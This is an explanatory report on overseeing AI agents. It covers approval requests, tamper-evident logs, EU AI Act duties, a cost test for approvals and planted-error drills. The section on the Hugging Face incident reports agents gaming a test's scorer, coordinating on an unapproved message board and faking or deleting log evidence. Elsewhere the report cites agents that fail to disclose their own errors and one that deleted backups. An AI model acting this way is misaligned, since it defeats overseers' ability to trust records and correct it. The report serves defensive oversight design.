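| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's averages. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with both displays, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

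The saving of 41 seconds could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

The checklist may explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark. In the travel office, a check mark next to "Adam has a seat" should appear only after a program has looked up the seat in the database.

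Displays that emphasise the agent's process may be even riskier. In the second study, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, as it would have in the Novak run.

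*Looks Fine to Me (2026)* found the same overconfidence in programming. Its 36 participants worked with an agent whose output sometimes contained a hidden defect. When they missed it, they were often still highly confident, because they had made only generic checks or misread evidence of it. A specific question such as "Do these two customers have the same first name?" is likely to help Lena more than a general request to review the run.

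### The full trace an investigator needs

Three weeks later, an investigator has to find out why the agent merged the Novaks' records and whether it merged any others for the same reason. The investigator needs every log entry, including the searches, as well as what the agent read, the rules in force at the time and the model version. Without the search results, nobody could see that the agent had relied on a shared phone number.

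A harness's record of an agent's run is useful even to a reader who didn't watch the run. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the three models identified the fault an agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had this record, but in at most 17% when they had only the finished code.

Careful readers often fail to notice that a record is false. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each. The most accurate model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Twenty people also read the records, with three people assigned to each, and the majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's record with outside records before reading it.

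Named fields make searches much more precise. In one of the simulated investigations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the field that holds the rule's name returned only the relevant entry. The researchers chose the search terms, so a skilled investigator might get better results from a text search. The travel office needs to find every merge in which the two first names differed, and it can do so only if the log keeps the earlier values in a form that a program can read.

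### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face incident

Sometimes the investigators come from another organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

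Investigators used the records to reconstruct how large the incident was and how it developed. According to Brömme's summary, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating.

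These efforts included attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators couldn't trust every transcript. Brömme describes attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and limited demonstrations in which faked tool calls worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Any agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, so the log should be kept where the agent can't access it.

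The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company could redact their report. They state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers have to trust them on this.

Answering other questions takes more than the records of a single incident. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. It also wants them to be able to search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. A travel office can prepare for a smaller investigation by keeping the agent's settings and a test copy of the database, so that somebody can repeat the run.

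### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who it concerns | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it |
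| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. As Zhao reports, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 rather than Articles 19 and 26.

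An agent that corrects tour bookings is probably not a high-risk system. If the office used an agent to screen job applicants, it probably would be, and the office would have a deployer's duties. Even then, meeting Article 12 wouldn't prove that a person had approved a particular email. The article requires automatic logging but not hash chains, and, as Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle such a question.

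### What recording costs

Storage is the smallest problem with keeping a log. At 512 bytes each, a million entries take up about half a gigabyte, though saved records and outside logs add more. The larger problem is that the log becomes another place where private data can leak. The entry for the Novak merge refers to two people, two passport numbers and a copy of everything Lena saw.

Sharif proposes keeping only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log and storing any original data separately, with restricted access. This protects long texts well, but not phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Hashes also can't restore Adam's record, so the office still needs the saved copies and has to protect them as carefully as the booking database.

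An auditor rarely needs the whole record. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. Access stays limited only while the operator controls which keys it hands over. Each batch also has a master key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch.

Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. If Adam asks the office to erase his data, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a marker showing when and why it was deleted, and keeps the original hash so the chain can continue. An auditor can then see that an entry is gone but not what it contained. Lena shouldn't be able to delete the record of her own approval without a second person's agreement.

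The office also has to decide how long to keep each kind of data. An error like Adam's may come to light only on the day of departure, so the saved copies have to last longer than the tour. One possible arrangement is:

| Data | Who can read it | How long the office keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved customer records and copies of approval requests | Whoever is repairing an error | Until 30 days after the tour |
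| Short history with names | Staff who handle bookings | Until 30 days after the tour |
| Full entries with customer numbers instead of names | Marta and any investigator | Until 12 months after the tour |

When the office deletes the saved copies, the interface has to stop offering to undo the merge.

The log also monitors the staff, because it shows how quickly Lena answers each request and how often she is wrong. Sharif recommends identifying people by a pseudonym or a role, and the office could keep the list of real names separately for investigations. The office should tell staff what it records and who can see it. If they expect the log to be used against them, they may refuse every difficult request or leave it for a colleague.

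## Weighing the cost of prevention against the speed of recovery

Approval requests, saved copies and logs all take money and staff time. An hour Lena spends answering requests is an hour she can't spend checking finished work or practising a restoration. Some designers would spend most of that time on approvals before the agent acts, and others would spend it on checking and recovery. They disagree mainly about the actions in the middle of the office's table. Both sides would let the agent search the mailbox freely but wouldn't let it delete every copy of a customer record.

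### The case for prevention

Some errors are impossible to repair as soon as they happen. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated tasks, such as telecoms customer service. In 30 runs of one test suite, they checked step by step whether a fix was still possible. For nine errors, they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the wrong action itself, so a fast stop button would not have helped. Fourteen other errors were still repairable at the end of the run.

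A repairable error can still do damage until somebody notices it, and agents seldom point it out. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool still reports success. Dokme and colleagues restored the state just after each error and let 12 models continue. Without repair instructions, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs. No other model did so in more than 6% of its runs, even when the researchers had told it about the error. In tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

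People can also be slow to notice mistakes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of an agent in daily use, reports that past failures that produced plausible output took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect. If the office keeps backups for only 30 days, it can't use them to undo an error that takes 60 days to find.

Attempts at recovery can also fail. *SecondChance* counted a recovery as complete if the agent corrected the error, did no further damage and finished the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the customer. The best model recovered completely in 16% of its runs on its own and 27% with repair instructions. Some of the errors had no known fix, but the best rate was 54% even among errors with a proven fix. Agents sometimes undid their own repairs. In tests by Sah and colleagues, agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only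 46.7% of those same tasks when the researchers introduced a fault.

A person may do much better than these agents at restoring a saved copy, but people's repairs also fail. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, warn that recovery software is often untested or faulty because it is hard to test. They also cite research in which people's error rates rose to between 10% and 100% under stress. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them along with the database in a single request. For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

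### The case for recovery

Prevention works best against errors that somebody has foreseen. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* builds on an earlier study of 22 incidents. In that study, an audit would have prevented none of the incidents the first time but would have blocked 87% from happening again. The travel office likewise wrote its rule about dates of birth because the agent had already merged two relatives' records. A saved copy of both records would have helped even though nobody had foreseen that error.

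An approval request could in principle catch an unforeseen error, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Aza Raskin's argument for undo over warnings, in A List Apart, predicts this kind of failure. He considers losing people's work the worst thing software can do, followed by distracting them and then giving them needless work. A warning that makes people type something before they continue can do all three. Raskin also describes how he deleted the wrong event from Google Calendar, which had a warning but no undo, and couldn't tell what he had deleted.

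His rule depends on undo being available. One reader accidentally deleted a contact from a phone with neither a warning nor an undo, and pointed out that even a warning would have been better than nothing.

Computer scientists made a similar case for servers. Patterson, Brown and colleagues, in *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), treat hardware faults, software bugs and operators' errors as facts to cope with. They therefore concentrate on shortening repairs instead of making failures rarer. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), gives the standard formula behind this approach:

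availability = average time to failure / (average time to failure + average time to repair)

If a booking server runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair, it is available 99.90% of the time. Either doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises this to 99.95%. Fox adds that repair time is much easier to measure. Checking a claim that a disk lasts 120 years takes many machine-years, but a team can time a repair in an afternoon or a few days.

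Short failures can also do less harm than long ones. In April 2002, eBay was largely unavailable for 280 minutes. By Fox's calculation, a six-minute outage every week would have given the same availability, but each one would have affected far fewer users.

Fast repair also gives people more freedom to try things. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store that lets administrators reverse their own mistakes and unexpected software problems. An agent with a reliable undo could likewise do more work without waiting for permission. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may differ from the rest, and auto mode relies on automated review rather than undo, so the figure is only a rough indication of what people might gain from fewer interruptions.

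The comparison with servers doesn't hold for effects such as sent emails, which a restart can't undo. Prevention also reduces how often anyone needs to recover, and Brown and Patterson themselves regard recovery as a complement to it.

### A cost test for approval requests

Which side is right about a particular action depends largely on how often recovery works and what happens when it doesn't. The test below is this text's own. It comes from none of the works cited, and nobody has tried it in practice. It uses six quantities:

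- *c*, the cost of one approval request, mainly the person's time
- *e*, the probability that the proposed action is wrong
- *d*, the detection rate
- *r*, the chance that recovery works after an error
- *k*, the cost of a successful recovery
- *L*, the loss if recovery fails

Without a request, an error costs *k* if recovery works and *L* if it doesn't, so the average cost of one error is *r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *L*. Multiplying this by *e* gives the average loss per action. A request prevents the share *d* of that loss, so it pays for itself when

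*c* < *e* × *d* × [*r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *L*]

Suppose a large American tour operator uses an agent like Lena's. A request costs $0.50, 1% of actions are wrong, and staff catch 13.6% of those, the same share that Anthropic's testers caught. A successful recovery costs $20, and an unrecovered error costs $5,000.

| Chance that recovery works | Average cost of an error | Saved by a $0.50 request | Does it pay? |
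| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | $69.80 | $0.09 | No |
| 90% | $518 | $0.70 | Yes |
| 0% | $5,000 | $6.80 | Yes |

With these figures, the approval request is no longer worthwhile once recovery works more than about 93% of the time. That percentage has to cover the whole recovery, from noticing the error to checking the result. If staff notice 95% of errors in time and can recover from 98% of those, the overall rate is 93.1%, almost exactly the break-even point.

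The operator can't take *r* from a published test either. In *PrecogUI* (2026), agents that had gone wrong in a graphical interface resumed successfully in about 70% to 73% of cases after going back or restoring a saved state. The rate in *SecondChance* was 27%, but the tasks and definitions of success differ.

Better recovery can save much more than a request. If the operator raises *r* from 90% to 99%, the average loss per action falls from $5.18 to $0.70. This saves $4.48, more than six times what the request saves at 90%. The operator should improve its saved copies first if that costs less than $4.48 per action.

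An approval request can be worth its cost and still leave most of the risk. When recovery is impossible, the average loss is $50 per action without a request and $43.20 with one. An automated reviewer that caught 89% of the errors would reduce the loss to $5.50, and a limit that made the action impossible would eliminate it. For such actions, the operator should look for a stronger control even though the request is worth making.

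### What routine requests cost the important ones

The test treats each request separately, so it ignores approval fatigue. For an action that nobody can reverse, the decline in Anthropic's study, from about 17% detection early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, reduces the protection from

1% × 17% × $5,000 = $8.50

to

1% × 5% × $5,000 = $2.50

The decline costs $6 of protection on that one action. If the fifty earlier requests were all for actions with a 99% recovery rate, each cost about $0.41 more than it saved, so the operator would have lost roughly $20 in total on requests that also weakened its most important check.

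This assumes that the earlier requests caused the decline, which Anthropic's study doesn't prove. But even if the requests had no effect on attention, the operator would still save the $20 by dropping them.

### What the formula leaves out

Staff sometimes refuse correct actions. If they wrongly refuse 3% of them, and each refusal costs $10 in delays and extra work, the average cost of an approval request rises by about $0.30, to $0.80. At a 90% recovery rate, each request saves only $0.70, which is now less than it costs.

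Undetected errors have the opposite effect. If staff find only one wrong merge in three, a request is worth three times as much as the formula suggests. The measured recovery rate will also be too high, because nobody tries to repair an error they haven't found.

The formula also uses averages, which hide the danger of several recoveries failing together. In a month with 1,000 actions, the operator can expect ten errors. With a 99% recovery rate, unrecovered losses average $500 a month. But if all ten recoveries depend on the same backup, the operator may lose nothing in most months and $50,000 in the month when the backup is broken. A small business might not survive that month, so it should keep a second backup that doesn't depend on the first.

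Errors can also lead to further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a conceptual model of how much an agent should do without review:

average cost per action = *R* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + *β* × *a*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *R* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly unreviewed errors add to one another. If *β* is zero, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than *R* and nothing when *h* is smaller. If *β* is above zero, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest cost. In the book's examples, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is about a third of *R*, but only 8% when *h* is four-fifths of *R*.

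The book's model assumes that a review prevents all the harm. If people catch only 13.6% of errors and errors don't spread, reviewing everything is worthwhile only when the harm is more than seven times the cost of the review. The model is useful for showing the effect of spreading errors, while the cost test above shows the effect of weak review and working recovery.

Finally, the person who saves money by skipping a request may not be the one who bears the risk. Adam Novak never chose to use the agent. The office can include his spoiled holiday in *L*, but he still hasn't agreed to the risk. The office shouldn't drop a safeguard against leaving customers without a seat just because it costs more than it saves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends letting people in Adam's position dispute an action too, using an identifier and a contact point that leads to its record. The office could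 put a reference number in every email the agent sends.

### Measuring the numbers with planted errors

An office can estimate most of these quantities by planting harmless errors, a method that combines the fake approval requests and restoration drills described earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers run a similar test, planting flaws in their agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. This tests the whole process, including work the software never sends to a reviewer.

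For the travel office, the test could go as follows:

1. Create an imaginary tour with imaginary customers in the booking system. Their email addresses belong to the office, and the payment system can't charge or refund them.
2. Plant errors in two places. Some appear as approval requests, such as a merge of two relatives with the same phone number. Others appear in the history as finished work.
3. Give a list of the planted errors to someone who isn't taking part. That person removes any that nobody finds by an agreed date.
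4. Record when each error happened, when software or a person first flagged it, when somebody reviewed the flag and when the records were correct again.
5. Rehearse the restoration, sometimes with a complication. A colleague might have edited the record, the newest copy might be missing, or the database administrator might be on holiday.
6. Check a random sample of real actions that staff approved, and count how many requests were unnecessary because the agent was right.

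Recording the times separately shows where the delay is. If the software flags errors within a minute but Lena reviews the flags two days later, faster detection won't help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that a surge of flags can lengthen the wait even when the monitoring is accurate.

The rehearsals should include failures during the repair, because Brown and Patterson expect people to make further mistakes under pressure. They recommend realistic drills on the live system, which the office can run with the imaginary tour without risking a customer's booking. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) adds that recovery needs a stopping rule, since it can repeat or stall. The office might allow two attempts and then call the person who manages the database.

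The office needs a separate rehearsal for undoing updates to the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an old instruction may not be enough. The office may also need the earlier settings, tool versions and memory format, along with the steps for converting stored data back.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If staff find 7 of 50 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. After 30 successful restorations in a row, the true recovery rate could still be as low as about 90%. In the tour operator's example, that is low enough to make an approval request worthwhile. It would take 42 successes without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is above 93%, and about 300 to be confident that it is above 99%. These counts assume that the rehearsals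 are as difficult as real recoveries.

### When to tighten or loosen approvals

The office should apply the results separately to each kind of action, since merges and refunds have little in common:

| Measurement | Reason to tighten | Reason to loosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Most planted errors get past both software and staff | Staff reliably find the same errors in finished work, while they can still undo them |
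| Time to notice | Errors surface after the undo period has ended | Errors surface well before it ends |
| Time to restore | Customers or colleagues rely on the wrong data before staff can correct it | Staff finish before anyone relies on the data |
| Work lost | The restoration erases a colleague's changes | Colleagues' changes survive in every rehearsal |
| Needless interruptions | Checks show that staff often approve wrong actions | Checks show that nearly all the agent's proposals were right |

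An office can tighten its controls without adding approval requests. If staff miss most of the planted errors in those requests, the office needs a better request, a limit on the agent's actions or an automated reviewer, because asking more often will probably make things worse. If the office can't reliably restore its data, requiring approval temporarily can protect customers until somebody repairs the backup.

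One good measurement isn't enough to justify removing an approval request. Staff might restore a wrongly merged record in two minutes every time but take three weeks to notice the mistake. The office should let the agent merge records without asking only if people notice errors in time, the restoration works and colleagues' changes survive. It can then remove the request for one kind of merge, keep planting errors and compare the results with earlier ones.

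Being able to restore the database quickly does not justify asking for approval less often before sending emails or issuing refunds. The office should repeat the tests after changing the agent's model or the booking system, since either change can alter the error rate and the chance of recovery.
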